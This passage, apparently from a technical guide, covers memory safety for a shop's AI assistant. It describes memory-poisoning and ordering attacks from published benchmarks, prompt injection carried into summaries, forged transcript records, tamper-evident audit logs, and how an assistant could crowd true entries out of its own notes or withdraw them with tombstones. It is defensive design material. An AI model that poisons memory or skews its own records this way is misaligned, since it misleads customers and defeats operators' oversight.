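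The researchers also tried cleaning the text at different points. With GPT-4o mini, rewriting toxic summaries after they were written reduced the gap only to 0.086, while redacting toxic messages before the software stored or summarized them reduced it to 0.0004. The earlier cleaning had the added advantage of removing the hostile message from what the next agent read directly. With Llama, cleaning the memory worked about as well as cleaning the transcript.

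It still makes sense to filter before summarizing, because a filter can recognize an insult or a hidden instruction more easily in the original message than in a polite paraphrase. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan also point out that if a conversation contains a prompt injection, its summary will too. For the shop, this means screening transcripts at step one as well as notes at step three.

### The order in which a summarizer reads

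Even if every transcript is genuine and harmless, the resulting memory can depend on which ones the summarizer reads and in what order. In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) built 1,016 test cases, each with a clean and a manipulated version of how a memory forms. In one type, the agent learned from the same experiences in a different order. In another, the software kept a different selection from the same pool. In a third, the manipulated version kept the experiences genuine but changed the information about where their lesson applied.

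They counted only questions that a model answered as intended both without memory and with the clean memory. The table shows how often the manipulated memory then led the model to choose the undesirable answer on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Different order | Different selection | Different scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 95.1% | 84.3% | 71.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 86.8% | 71.3% | 64.5% |
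| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.5% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 56.7% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.8% | 68.9% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.1% | 52.4% | 46.9% |

These results come from orders and selections designed to mislead. Usually nobody is arranging a nightly summarizer's input to mislead it, so the tests with random orders are a better guide to ordinary use. With random orders, DeepSeek kept the intended answer in 77.5% of cases and Claude in 83.5%, compared with 42.1% and 62.4% for the designed orders. Random ordering therefore changed roughly one answer in five. That figure is somewhat inflated because the tests included only questions on which the clean order had worked.

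In the shop, for example, a summarizer that reads ten refusals of late returns and then one goodwill exception might treat the exception as a change in policy, but if it reads the exception first, it might treat it as an oddity. Further tests by Pan and colleagues suggest that the last position matters, and that the effect also depends on how the software updates memory.

The scope results match the house deposit example. When DeepSeek was given a memory with the wrong scope, it answered as intended in 99.4% of cases where the lesson applied, but in only 26.7% of cases where it didn't. A shop that tests its notes only on situations like the ones they came from would therefore miss the problem.

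None of the five defences tested on DeepSeek solved the problem. The best, A-MemGuard, cut the success rate of misleading orders from 56.8% to 21.4% but did not help against misleading selections. A keyword filter had no effect at all, as expected when the text contains nothing false or malicious. The benchmark measures susceptibility under controlled conditions, not how often such failures occur in deployed products.

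Batching also affects how useful the memory is. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a model the same records of household tasks either all at once or in a stream of small batches. Agents using the streamed memory scored 17 to 38 points lower. Grouping records by type of task also helped. Some of the damage comes from repeated rewriting, but the results also favor updating memory nightly rather than after every chat, with one pass for refunds and another for deliveries.

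### When the summarizer is the same model

Using the same model as both assistant and summarizer is convenient, and Anthropic's dreams offer only Claude models. The summarizer reads the transcript without a customer waiting, and may notice things the assistant missed. But it has the same gaps in knowledge and habits of judgment as the assistant.

Suppose the shop lets the summarizer read the refund policies and check what the assistant told customers. The assistant makes 20 mistakes a day. If the summarizer is an unrelated model that catches 80% of them, four reach the notes. If it is the same model as the assistant, and half of the mistakes come from a clause that the model misreads every time, it misses all ten of those and 20% of the other ten, so 12 reach the notes. The numbers are invented, but they show how a high catch rate on unrelated errors can make the check seem more reliable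 than it is.

Shared preferences are harder to detect because they involve no factual error. A model that tends to see a refund request as more noteworthy than a late delivery will probably do so in both roles, dwelling on the refund in the chat as the assistant and then choosing it for the note as the summarizer. Zhang and colleagues observe that many memory systems use one model both to write lessons and to monitor their quality, and say the failures they found are consistent with this arrangement being unreliable. Pan and colleagues also used the same model to form memories and act on them, but neither study isolates how much of the trouble comes from giving one model both roles.

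In the 2025 paper *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generate lists of numbers. Training a second model on those numbers increased its preference for owls, even though the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

The experiment concerned training, which changes a model's internal parameters. Reading a note leaves them unchanged, so the result is not evidence that an assistant can pick up hidden traits by reading innocent-looking notes from a summarizer of the same family. The result would become relevant if the developer later trained the assistant on the notes, or on conversations that included them.

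### Limiting what the summarizer can pass on

A summarizer from a different model family is less likely to share the assistant's particular mistakes, and using one is the first change to consider where the notes influence important decisions. It can still summarize badly. When Zhang and colleagues had the small model GPT-5-nano keep updating a good memory, the memory became less useful to all three models from another company that read it. Using another company's model may also mean sending customers' conversations to that company. In Anthropic's hosted service, a developer would have to run such a summarizer outside the dreaming feature and write its results to the store through the API.

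Fixed fields limit how much any summarizer can pass on. In place of a paragraph about each customer, the shop could allow records like this:

```yaml
request: return           # one of 8 permitted values
status: open              # one of 4 permitted values
source_message: 7         # software checks who wrote it
```

If a chat has 64 messages, the summarizer can choose between $8 \times 4 \times 64 = 2048$ records, so each record can carry at most 11 bits. By the same kind of estimate as before, a free-text note of 100 tokens could carry up to about 1,660 bits. Even one bit can do harm if one of the fields is "difficult customer", so the choice of fields deserves more thought than their number. Required fields can also make the summarizer include details it could leave out of prose. For example, a required field for the scope of a preference might have kept the remark about the house deposit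 from becoming a rule about all investments.

The disadvantage is that a form has no place for anything its designer didn't expect. Adding a box for "other comments" brings back most of the problem.

Source links allow some checks that don't depend on a model's judgment. If every entry must cite a message, software can confirm that the message exists and that the customer wrote it. If the entry must also quote the message exactly, software can reject invented quotations, though it can't check whether a quotation is representative.

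The summarizer also shouldn't receive the assistant's goals. If the assistant is instructed to keep refunds low, a summarizer that reads those instructions may select whatever helps the assistant refuse the next refund request. The same applies to the assistant's performance scores and private reasoning. Anthropic lets developers give a dream written instructions, such as what to focus on, and those instructions should come from a person, not from the agent whose sessions the dream will read.

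Training can connect the two models even if their prompts are separate. OpenAI evaluates dreaming partly by whether ChatGPT later answers well using the remembered facts, which is a sensible test of a memory. But if a developer trained the assistant and the summarizer together on scores from such a test, the incentivized episode, in Carlsmith's sense, would extend from the first conversation to the later one.

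Finally, the shop can delay using a new store. In the meantime, it can run the summarizer again on the same transcripts in shuffled order and hold back any entry that appears in only one version. Pan and colleagues didn't test this check, but it targets the weakness they found. It roughly doubles the cost of summarizing and can't catch an error that both versions share. If a problem appears after the new store is in use, the shop can reattach the old one, provided the summarizer didn't overwrite it.

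Holding notes back for a day also forces a customer who returns on Tuesday morning to explain Monday's problem again. The shop could shorten the delay for simple records, such as an open return, and keep the full delay for anything that describes the customer.

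## Keeping an append-only log that reveals tampering

The summarizer, the reviewers and anyone who investigates a mistake work from saved transcripts, so a person or program that can edit a transcript unnoticed can mislead all of them. File permissions reduce this risk, but the administrator who sets them can also lift them, and they don't show whether the text has changed. A designer can build an append-only log that reveals later changes.

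### Chaining the entries

The content hashes used to test a read-only store come from a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same fixed-length code. With a secure hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 32-byte codes, nobody can feasibly recover an unknown text from its code or find two different texts with the same code.

In a hash chain, software computes each link from the previous link and the new entry:

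$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, m_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m_i$ is entry $i$, the bars mean joining the two texts, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log has three entries. The links below are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Original link | Link after a change to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant: "You have 60 days to return the coat." | 7c1e | b90a |
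| 2. Customer: "Great, I'll do it next month." | 41d8 | e533 |
| 3. Summarizer's note: "Plans to return the coat next month." | a06f | 2c97 |

If someone changes 60 to 30 in the first entry, the link computed from it changes. The software uses each link to compute the next, so the second and third links change too, even though entries 2 and 3 are the same as before. If the culprit leaves the old links in place, a checker who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 1. If the culprit recomputes all three links, the chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept the old final link, a06f, can detect the change.

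Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes entry 3 and its link, the remaining two entries still form a valid chain, and a checker who doesn't know that the log once reached a06f will find nothing wrong. A hash chain therefore gives little protection against anyone who controls the shop's server if the latest link is stored only there. Keeping a copy of that 32-byte link elsewhere lets a checker detect tampering with any entry up to that point.

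### Merkle trees and short proofs

Chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 1 belongs to a chain of a million entries, a checker who has only the latest link needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Software hashes each entry, hashes the results two at a time, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

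```
                            root
                 ____________|____________
                |                         |
              h1-4                     [h5-8]
           _____|_____               _____|_____
          |           |             |           |
       [h1-2]       h3-4          h5-6        h7-8
        /  \        /  \          /  \        /  \
      h1    h2    h3   [h4]     h5    h6    h7    h8
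```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To check entry 3, the checker hashes it to get h3 and needs only the three hashes in brackets. Combining h3 with h4 gives h3-4, combining that with h1-2 gives h1-4, and combining that with h5-8 gives the root. If the result matches the root the checker already trusts, entry 3 is in the log, unchanged and in third place.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

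A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with everything in a shorter one. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The operator sends the hashes h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The auditor combines the first two to compute the old root and all three to compute the new one. If the results match the saved root and the log's current root, the first six entries are unchanged. The auditor can check this without seeing any of those entries.

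*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for logs of website certificates, gives the exact rules. A consistency proof for $n$ entries has at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or 672 bytes for the million-entry log. Before hashing, software puts a 0 byte in front of each entry and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an inner part of the tree as an entry.

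### From lab notebooks to untrusted loggers

These methods come from work on proving when a document was written. Numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to add a page to a paper lab notebook later, but a digital file has no comparable protection. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed a service that receives only a document's hash and returns a signed certificate containing information from the previous certificate. The service can't insert a back-dated document into the sequence, because other customers already hold the certificates that would have to come after it.

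The only fraud still possible was to fake a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. Publishing the latest hash makes this much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with the current hash printed in the New York Times.

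*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) deals with a log on a machine that an attacker later takes over. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine first shares a secret key with a trusted machine. For each entry, it uses the key to compute a check code, replaces the key with the key's hash, and erases the old key. An attacker who breaks in finds only the current key and can't work back to the earlier ones, so any forged old entry will have the wrong code. The trusted machine knows the first key, so it can derive the others and check the log.

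The method doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs. It reveals deletions when the two machines are next in contact, but can't prevent them. To prevent deletion, an operator needs a medium the machine can't erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, went further and assumed that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start. In their design, clients pass each signed root to auditors as soon as they receive it, and auditors demand both kinds of proof. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a particular event is in the log, while their prototype needed 3 KB. They also stressed that someone has to audit the log, because an operator who knows that nobody will audit an entry can change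 it without being caught.

### Certificate Transparency and differing views

The largest working example is Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs of website certificates. A browser accepts a site's encryption key because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it, but an authority may mistakenly give an impostor a valid certificate for somebody else's site. Monitors read the logs continuously and alert a site's owner to any certificate the owner didn't request. The logs make it hard to keep a bad certificate secret, but they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

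A dishonest log operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. As *Gyokuro* (2026) explains, the operator could show browsers a log that contains the bad certificate and show monitors one that doesn't. Both trees would be valid, so browsers and monitors would have to compare roots to detect the difference. Laurie and colleagues concede that the checks in their specification can't catch this, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

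*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes another attack, in which the operator signs a receipt for a certificate but never adds the certificate to the log. A monitor that hasn't seen the receipt has no reason to look for the missing entry. Google introduced a scheme for auditing the receipts.

Outside witnesses make it harder for a log to show different versions to different readers. A witness signs a log's root only after checking that it is consistent with the last root the witness signed. If several independent witnesses have signed the same root, a reader can be fairly confident that everyone sees the same log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices that trusted custodians run for this purpose. The devices never read a log's contents, so they can serve many kinds of log, but their signatures don't show whether an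 entry is legitimate.

Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (October 2026) describes how the logs helped after attackers hijacked domains under the country codes .gh, .sl and .as. The logs didn't prevent the attack, but after Chrome blocked the unauthorized certificates, its team used the logs to find and block certificates for other affected organizations.

The technology behind these logs changed in 2025 and 2026 because the original design had become expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reported that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, was spending almost a million dollars a year on cloud services for its logs. It was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. Its new logs store the tree as static files of 256 items each, which are much cheaper to serve than a database. They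 also add a certificate to the tree before returning the receipt. A receipt from the old logs was only a promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and some important logs had broken that promise. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now describes the old logs in the past tense.

*Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) proposes the next step, which is to build the logging into the certificate itself. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new authority that will issue these certificates at scale. Apple's policy for them includes a three-cosignature rule, according to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026).

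### A log for the shop's assistant

To transfer this design to an assistant, the shop has to decide who appends records, what they contain and who holds the latest root.

The chat software should append entries to the log. It already handles every message, and an assistant that wrote its own log could leave things out, especially after a prompt injection. In Schneier and Kelsey's terms, such an assistant is a logging machine that an attacker may already control. The software should also follow the newer certificate logs by adding each reply to the log before sending it, so that no customer receives an answer the shop hasn't recorded.

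*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that logs for agents capture inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including how retrieved information influenced decisions. For a memory system, the essential records are these:

| Record | In the coat example | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The system prompt and the customer's question | What the customer asked and which instructions applied |
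| Retrieved entries | The search query, and the hash and version of the 30-day rule | Whether the assistant had the rule when it answered |
| Output | "You have 60 days to return the coat" | What the shop promised |
| Write | The night-time note, its writer and its source messages | How the promise reached memory |

The second row is the easiest to forget. Without it, an investigator can't tell whether the assistant ignored the rule or the search never returned it, and the two faults need different fixes.

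Recording the complete context for every reply takes a lot of space. If the assistant sends 20,000 replies a day with an average context of 40 KB, the records take up 800 MB a day. Storing only a 32-byte hash of each context reduces this to 640 KB, but an investigator can't reconstruct a text from its hash. A sensible compromise is to store each policy version and message once and have the records refer to them by hash, provided the shop keeps those texts for as long as the log.

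Someone with no interest in helping the shop rewrite its records should hold the latest root. If the shop sent it to an outside auditor every night, it could still rewrite the current day's records undetected. Sending it every hour shortens this window and takes only 768 bytes a day. Schneier and Kelsey described this frequency as a setting that a designer adjusts according to how often break-ins seem likely.

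Customers can also help. If the shop sends each customer a signed receipt and an inclusion proof with her transcript, it can't later produce a log in which the assistant promised 30 days. The proof can expose another customer's entry, though, because it contains the hash of a neighbouring one. In the tree above, the proof for entry 3 includes h4. If entry 4 is another customer's one-word reply, the recipient could guess it by hashing a few likely words and comparing the results with h4. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. *MemMark* (2026), a design for marking and auditing an agent's memory decisions, includes a random value in every hash it records.

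### Memory versions and research systems

Managed Agents already provides part of such a log by keeping versions of each entry. Each version includes a hash of the text and records who made the change. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* distinguishes changes by an agent session, an API key, a service account and a human user. If an agent made the change, the version identifies the session but not the person who started it. The versions remain after someone deletes the entry, and only redaction can alter them.

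Deleting the whole store also deletes its saved versions. According to the June 2026 guide, Anthropic may also delete all but recent versions after the usual 30 days. If a customer disputes a note six weeks after it was written, and the summarizer has rewritten it every night since, the disputed version may be gone. Anthropic recommends exporting versions to keep them longer.

Relying on the history also means trusting the company that runs it. A version's hash covers only that version's content, so it can't reveal that a neighbouring version is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AWS CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in its cloud. CloudTrail provides hashes for checking the log, but the customer has to trust Amazon, so the hashes don't help in a dispute with Amazon. *Agent Flight Recorder* anchors its audit trails on a public blockchain instead.

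The shop can get most of the benefit with a simpler system. Each night it could export the new memory versions, add them to its own Merkle tree and send the root to the auditor. It would also have to export the session's event stream, because memory versions record only writes, while reads appear in the stream as ordinary tool calls.

Research systems rarely keep logs that reveal tampering. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and why, and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces. They collected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

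Some 2026 designs record things that an ordinary version history omits. *MemLineage* (2026) stores the hash of each entry in a Merkle log and tracks which earlier entries a model used to produce it. The software can then refuse a sensitive action if the context contains an entry that depends too strongly on outside text. *MutMem* (2026) signs changes to retrieval weights, which affect how readily a search returns an entry. A log of those changes could reveal tampering through retrieval statistics, which content hashes miss. *Right to History* (2026) records an agent's actions at the operating-system level, which should leave fewer gaps than logging each tool separately, just as a read-only directory is safer than a rule for one file tool.

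*MemMark* also stores an inclusion proof with each record when a session ends, so an investigator can check any surviving record against the signed root even if the rest of the log is lost.

### What an intact log leaves open

Even if every proof checks out, the assistant's statement that customers have 60 days is still false, and the log shows only that the assistant made it. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client can insert garbage, which the log will then preserve like any other entry. *AI Identity* (2026) similarly points out that an audit trail records whatever an agent does but can't verify that its intent was legitimate.

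An intact log can also be incomplete. If the software never recorded a phone call or a crashed session, no hash will reveal the gap. Numbering the messages in each chat exposes some omissions, and receipts let customers prove others, but neither method detects an event that nobody numbered or acknowledged. Haber and Stornetta warned that a time-stamp shows only that a document existed by a certain time. If an employee approves a refund on Monday and invents the justification on Thursday, the Thursday entry will still have a valid time-stamp.

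A complete record of what the assistant read isn't enough to explain its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish the evidence that supports a conclusion from the events that influenced it, because a false memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The retrieved-entries row in the shop's log shows that the 30-day rule was in the context, but not whether it affected the answer.

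The most important limit of an append-only log, as far as influence is concerned, is that the assistant can change what reaches its context without deleting anything. If $a_t$ is what it adds in session $t$, the store grows as $M_{t+1} = M_t \,\|\, a_t$. The old entries stay fixed, but new ones can displace them from the search results. If the search software returns five entries and the assistant has appended five notes about customers who expected 60 days, a search for "60 days coat return" may return all five notes and leave out the 30-day rule. Every inclusion and consistency proof still succeeds. False notes can also build on one another, because the assistant reads the earlier ones before it writes the next.

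The shop can limit this by reserving some of the five places for entries written by staff. It should be equally careful about tombstones, which are markers that withdraw an entry. *MemLineage* supports them, and an append-only memory needs something like them to correct mistakes. But if the search software skips withdrawn entries, an assistant that can append a tombstone can in effect delete entries. So only someone who would have been allowed to delete an entry should be allowed to withdraw it.

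### A log for auditors and a log the model rereads

So far, "log" has covered two things that a designer should keep apart.

| | Audit log | Reread log |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Investigators, and customers in a dispute | The assistant, in later sessions |
| Contents | Everything, including mistakes and attacks | Only what should guide later answers |
| Main risk | Missing records | Wrong or one-sided entries |
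| Effect on the assistant's later input | None, unless someone copies from it | Direct |

An audit log should be as complete as possible, so it has to preserve the false promise and any hidden instructions from a hostile web page. This makes the log dangerous to load into the assistant's context. The assistant does not need access to it, and its file tools and search function should not be able to open it.

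Making the reread log append-only is optional but has some benefit. The assistant can't remove a customer's own words that contradict its summary, and the software can check entries before loading them. In the experiments on resumed sessions, three coding agents loaded a forged record from a saved transcript as though the user had typed it. The software could have rejected the forgery if it had first checked each record against a root stored where the forger couldn't access it. The assistant's own 60-day promise would pass the same check because the assistant did write it.

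The separation can also fail after an investigation. Managed Agents has no restore command, so a developer who wants an old version back has to write its text into the live store, where the assistant will read it. An operator might also have a language model search the audit log for recurring problems and save its findings as new guidance. Those findings need the same review as any other proposed entry. Keeping everything also creates a legal problem, since Ding and colleagues note that honouring a request for erasure would break the rule that the ledger never changes.

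## Preventing errors that grow when the assistant rereads its own notes

False notes that build on one another can do more harm than a single mistake, because the later ones look like fresh evidence for the first.

### How one mistake becomes five notes

Suppose the shop lets its assistant learn from past cases by searching notes from earlier chats. After each chat, the software stores a short note on what the customer asked and what the assistant decided. On Monday the assistant wrongly accepts the return of a coat bought 50 days ago, and the software stores "Coat, 50 days old: return accepted." On Tuesday another customer wants to return boots after seven weeks. The assistant finds Monday's note and accepts the boots, and the software stores a second note. By Friday a search returns five notes recording the same decision, and a manager who reads them might think the shop normally accepts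 such returns.

Each of the five notes accurately records what the assistant decided, so checking them against the transcripts would find no errors. If a nightly summarizer writes the notes, the loop works the same way, but each cycle takes a day. A fixed read-only store does not create this loop on its own.

Language models readily copy stored cases. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested three agents, mostly with the small model GPT-4o mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified network attacks. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which helps when the stored output was right.

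Each agent started with 100 to 180 stored cases and then followed one of four rules for adding more. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| What the software added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
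| Tasks whose result matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was clear for only two. Strict selection worked best for all three, but the researchers had the correct answers to compare with, so it represents a reviewer who is never wrong. A team that can't check its notes that well might be better off with a fixed store.

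Xiong and colleagues also tested whether errors in the stored cases hurt the driving agent's performance. When they replaced the outputs in the retrieved cases with correct ones, the agent immediately did better. Its advantage over the agent using uncorrected cases kept growing when the memory stored everything or relied on a language model's judgment of what to store, which suggests that errors were building up. When selection was strict, the gap gradually closed.

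### Why early entries matter most

Take an append-only store with $n$ entries, of which a share $f$ is false. If the next entry is false with probability $p$, the expected share afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}[f'] = \frac{nf + p}{n+1} = f + \frac{p-f}{n+1}$$

If a store has 10 entries, half of them false, and the next entry has a 0.7 chance of being false, adding it raises the expected share of false entries to 5.7/11, or 51.8%. With 100 entries, half of them false, the same addition raises the expected share only to 50.7/101, or 50.2%, which is about a ninth of the increase in the smaller store.

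The relevant $n$ is the number of entries on one subject that compete for the same search. The shop may have 10,000 entries in total, but when it starts selling furniture, it has no entries on furniture returns, so the first few notes will have a lot of influence.

If $p$ stayed at 0.7, the damage would be limited. After 90 more entries, the small store would be about 68% false, and the false share would never settle above 70%. But $p$ isn't fixed when the assistant reads the store before it writes. The more false entries it reads, the more likely it is to add another.

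Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured how strongly models respond in this way. They call the measurement the copy function, $\gamma(\varphi)$, which is the probability that a model gives a false answer when a fraction $\varphi$ of the entries it has just read are false. If the software draws $k$ entries and $j$ of them are false, then averaging over the possible draws gives

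$$p(f) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \Pr(j \mid f)\,\gamma(j/k)$$

The false share tends to rise when $p(f) > f$ and to fall when $p(f) < f$.

### Stores that end mostly true or mostly false

In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues invented a company and a figure for it, such as 68.91 million, and put ten entries about the company in a store. Nine of the ten had the same digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the software drew eight entries at random, a model answered a plain question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store. The prompt contained no warning about errors.

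A rule change can make nine out of ten entries false. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14 and adds one entry with the new rule, nine older notes may still reflect the 30-day rule.

Five open models each did 44 runs. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false entries (about 95% false on average), 39 ended with mostly true entries (about 16% false), and only eight ended in between. The average over all runs was 79% false, but only 18 runs came within ten percentage points of it. A shop that tracked the average error rate across its subjects would therefore learn little about any one of them. No run could end with more than 159 false entries out of 160 (99.38%), because the one true entry can't be removed from an append-only store.

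Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B, on different made-up facts, show that runs can diverge early. In both, the first search returned seven false entries and one true one. In one run, the model answered correctly, went on to do so in 148 of 150 steps, and left a store that was 7% false. In the other, it copied the false figure, and the store ended up 99.38% false, which was the limit.

In 12 of the first 15 runs, the change in the false share after two steps, up or down, correctly predicted the final outcome, and waiting until step 30 didn't improve the prediction. The arithmetic above doesn't fully explain this, because in principle a store could still reach either extreme from anywhere until about step 49. Chen and colleagues tried several explanations, but their own data contradicted them. Early entries apparently matter even more than the formula implies, and nobody has yet found out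 why.

Copying explains why there are two outcomes. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a random process that ignored the store's contents and wrote a false entry 30% of the time, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle region that real runs nearly always avoided.

The copy function also gives a threshold above which false entries tend to spread. When false entries are rare, the probability that a draw of eight contains one is about $8f$. If the model copies that lone false entry with probability $c$, the probability that the next entry is false is about $8fc$, which exceeds $f$ when $c$ is greater than 1/8. Chen and colleagues tested the threshold on 36 real facts about capital cities, using another real capital as each planted error. It correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

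The threshold is less useful in a store that is already mostly false. In the experiment with the made-up figures, four of the five models should have drifted toward the truth on average, but most of their runs ended mostly false. A developer who wants to measure copying also needs many subjects. A curve measured on three made-up facts predicted that Gemma's store would end mostly false in 8.5% of runs, but the actual figure was 68.2%. A curve measured on 44 facts predicted 61.4%.

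Knowledge from training gives some protection. When all eight entries named the wrong capital, the models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. With the made-up figures, they copied the error every time. A customer's preferences and a shop's return period aren't in the training data, so an assistant's notes are probably closer to the made-up figures.

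Larger models aren't necessarily safer. Chen and colleagues had expected commercial models' stores to end mostly false in fewer than half of runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's did so in all 20 and GPT-4o's in 14 of 20. Both models are now old, and the experiment repeated one question without letting the model look anything up. Even a store that starts mostly true can end mostly false. Gemma's did so in 10 of 20 runs when only one of its ten starting entries was false.

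### Early corrections, filters, labels and ranking

Chen and colleagues next tested how the timing of a fixed amount of correction affects the results. In each run, 15 of the 150 new entries were guaranteed to be true. When these entries came at the start, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they were evenly spread, 40% when they came at the end, and 47% with no correction. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a later experiment with larger amounts of correction and 220 runs for each schedule.

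The formula accounts for the order. Adding 15 true entries to a store of 10 multiplies the false share by 10/25, a cut of 60%, but adding them to a store of 145 multiplies it by 145/160, a cut of only 9%.

A filter that admits only entries consistent with existing ones can do harm when most of the existing entries are false. Chen and colleagues let an answer into the store only if it agreed with the majority of the entries the model had just read. In stores that started 10% false, the filter helped or made no difference with all five models. In stores that started 90% false, it made the outcome worse with all five because it rejected the correct answers. Three models that averaged 73%, 75% and 93% false without the filter all ended above 99% with it. This was the simplest possible filter, and real systems usually weigh other evidence too. A shop that wants such a filter would do better to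 compare new notes with its official policies than with its earlier notes.

Labelling each entry with its origin gave mixed results. When most entries in the store were false, labels reduced bad outcomes for only two of five models. One model's chance of copying a false entry fell from 80% to 22%, but another's rose from 31% to 58%. A label such as "written by the assistant" helps the model reading it only if those entries are wrong more often than the others. Recording each entry's origin is still useful for finding and removing errors later, but showing it to the model does not replace checking the entries.

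All of these experiments drew entries at random, while most real systems rank them by similarity to the question. In a test with two models, ranking made the initial majority, true or false, more likely to remain the majority. With ranking, the share of runs ending mostly false fell from 53% to 3% in stores that began 10% false, and rose from 93% to 100% in stores that began 90% false. The ranked search kept returning the same eight entries, so the initial entries continued to dominate. It couldn't favor true entries because the question contained no hint of which figure was right. This is a good reason to load official entries on a new subject before the assistant adds any notes about it.

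Even a badly contaminated append-only store still contains the truth, so a person who knows what to look for can recover it. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly between 13% and 23% of the time, but with eight separate searches, the correct answer appeared at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions.

### When software keeps rewriting the notes

Many memories merge new information into old entries instead of only appending it, and merging might correct earlier mistakes. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting errors in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images, then letting the rest of the conversation play out with all its later merges. As a control, they reordered the sentences in the same entries without changing any facts.

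When a fact was replaced with a plausible wrong value, the error was still in memory at the end of the conversation in 80% of 133 cases. The assistant then answered wrongly 45% of the time, compared with 2% in the control. In 97% of the wrong answers, it quoted the bad entry as evidence, so the answers looked well supported.

Independent copies of a fact greatly reduced the harm from wrong values. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when no other entry or image contained the right answer, and by 10 points when one did.

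When the researchers didn't tell the assistant that its answer was wrong, it found no fault in about two thirds of the cases with planted wrong values. Jiang and colleagues point out that when every entry and every earlier version contains the same wrong value, a check against memory will pass. Finding such an error probably requires information from outside the memory.

The repair method works backward from an answer to the stage where the error began. If the original note was wrong, it rewrites the note from the original conversation. On a benchmark of 1,711 questions, the method fixed 94 of 467 wrong answers and broke 44 of 1,244 correct ones. The largest gain was on questions about contradictions, where accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. These questions often depended on a detail that was in the original conversation but missing from the first note.

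Some agents keep a single running summary and rewrite it after every step. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) use the term self-consistency bias for a false claim persisting from one version of the summary to the next. Agreement between two versions proves little, since the agent wrote the second partly from the first. In one run that they followed claim by claim, errors persisted even after the agent observed evidence against them, though one run can't show how common this is. They also warn that a summary can lose errors just by dropping old information, so a tester should count the true facts that survive as well as the false ones.

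*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that lost almost all of its notes in a single rewrite. The agent was learning to use simulated phone apps, and a model rewrote its notes after each step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no notes. The proposed remedy is to add and edit small, separate items and never rewrite the whole text at once.

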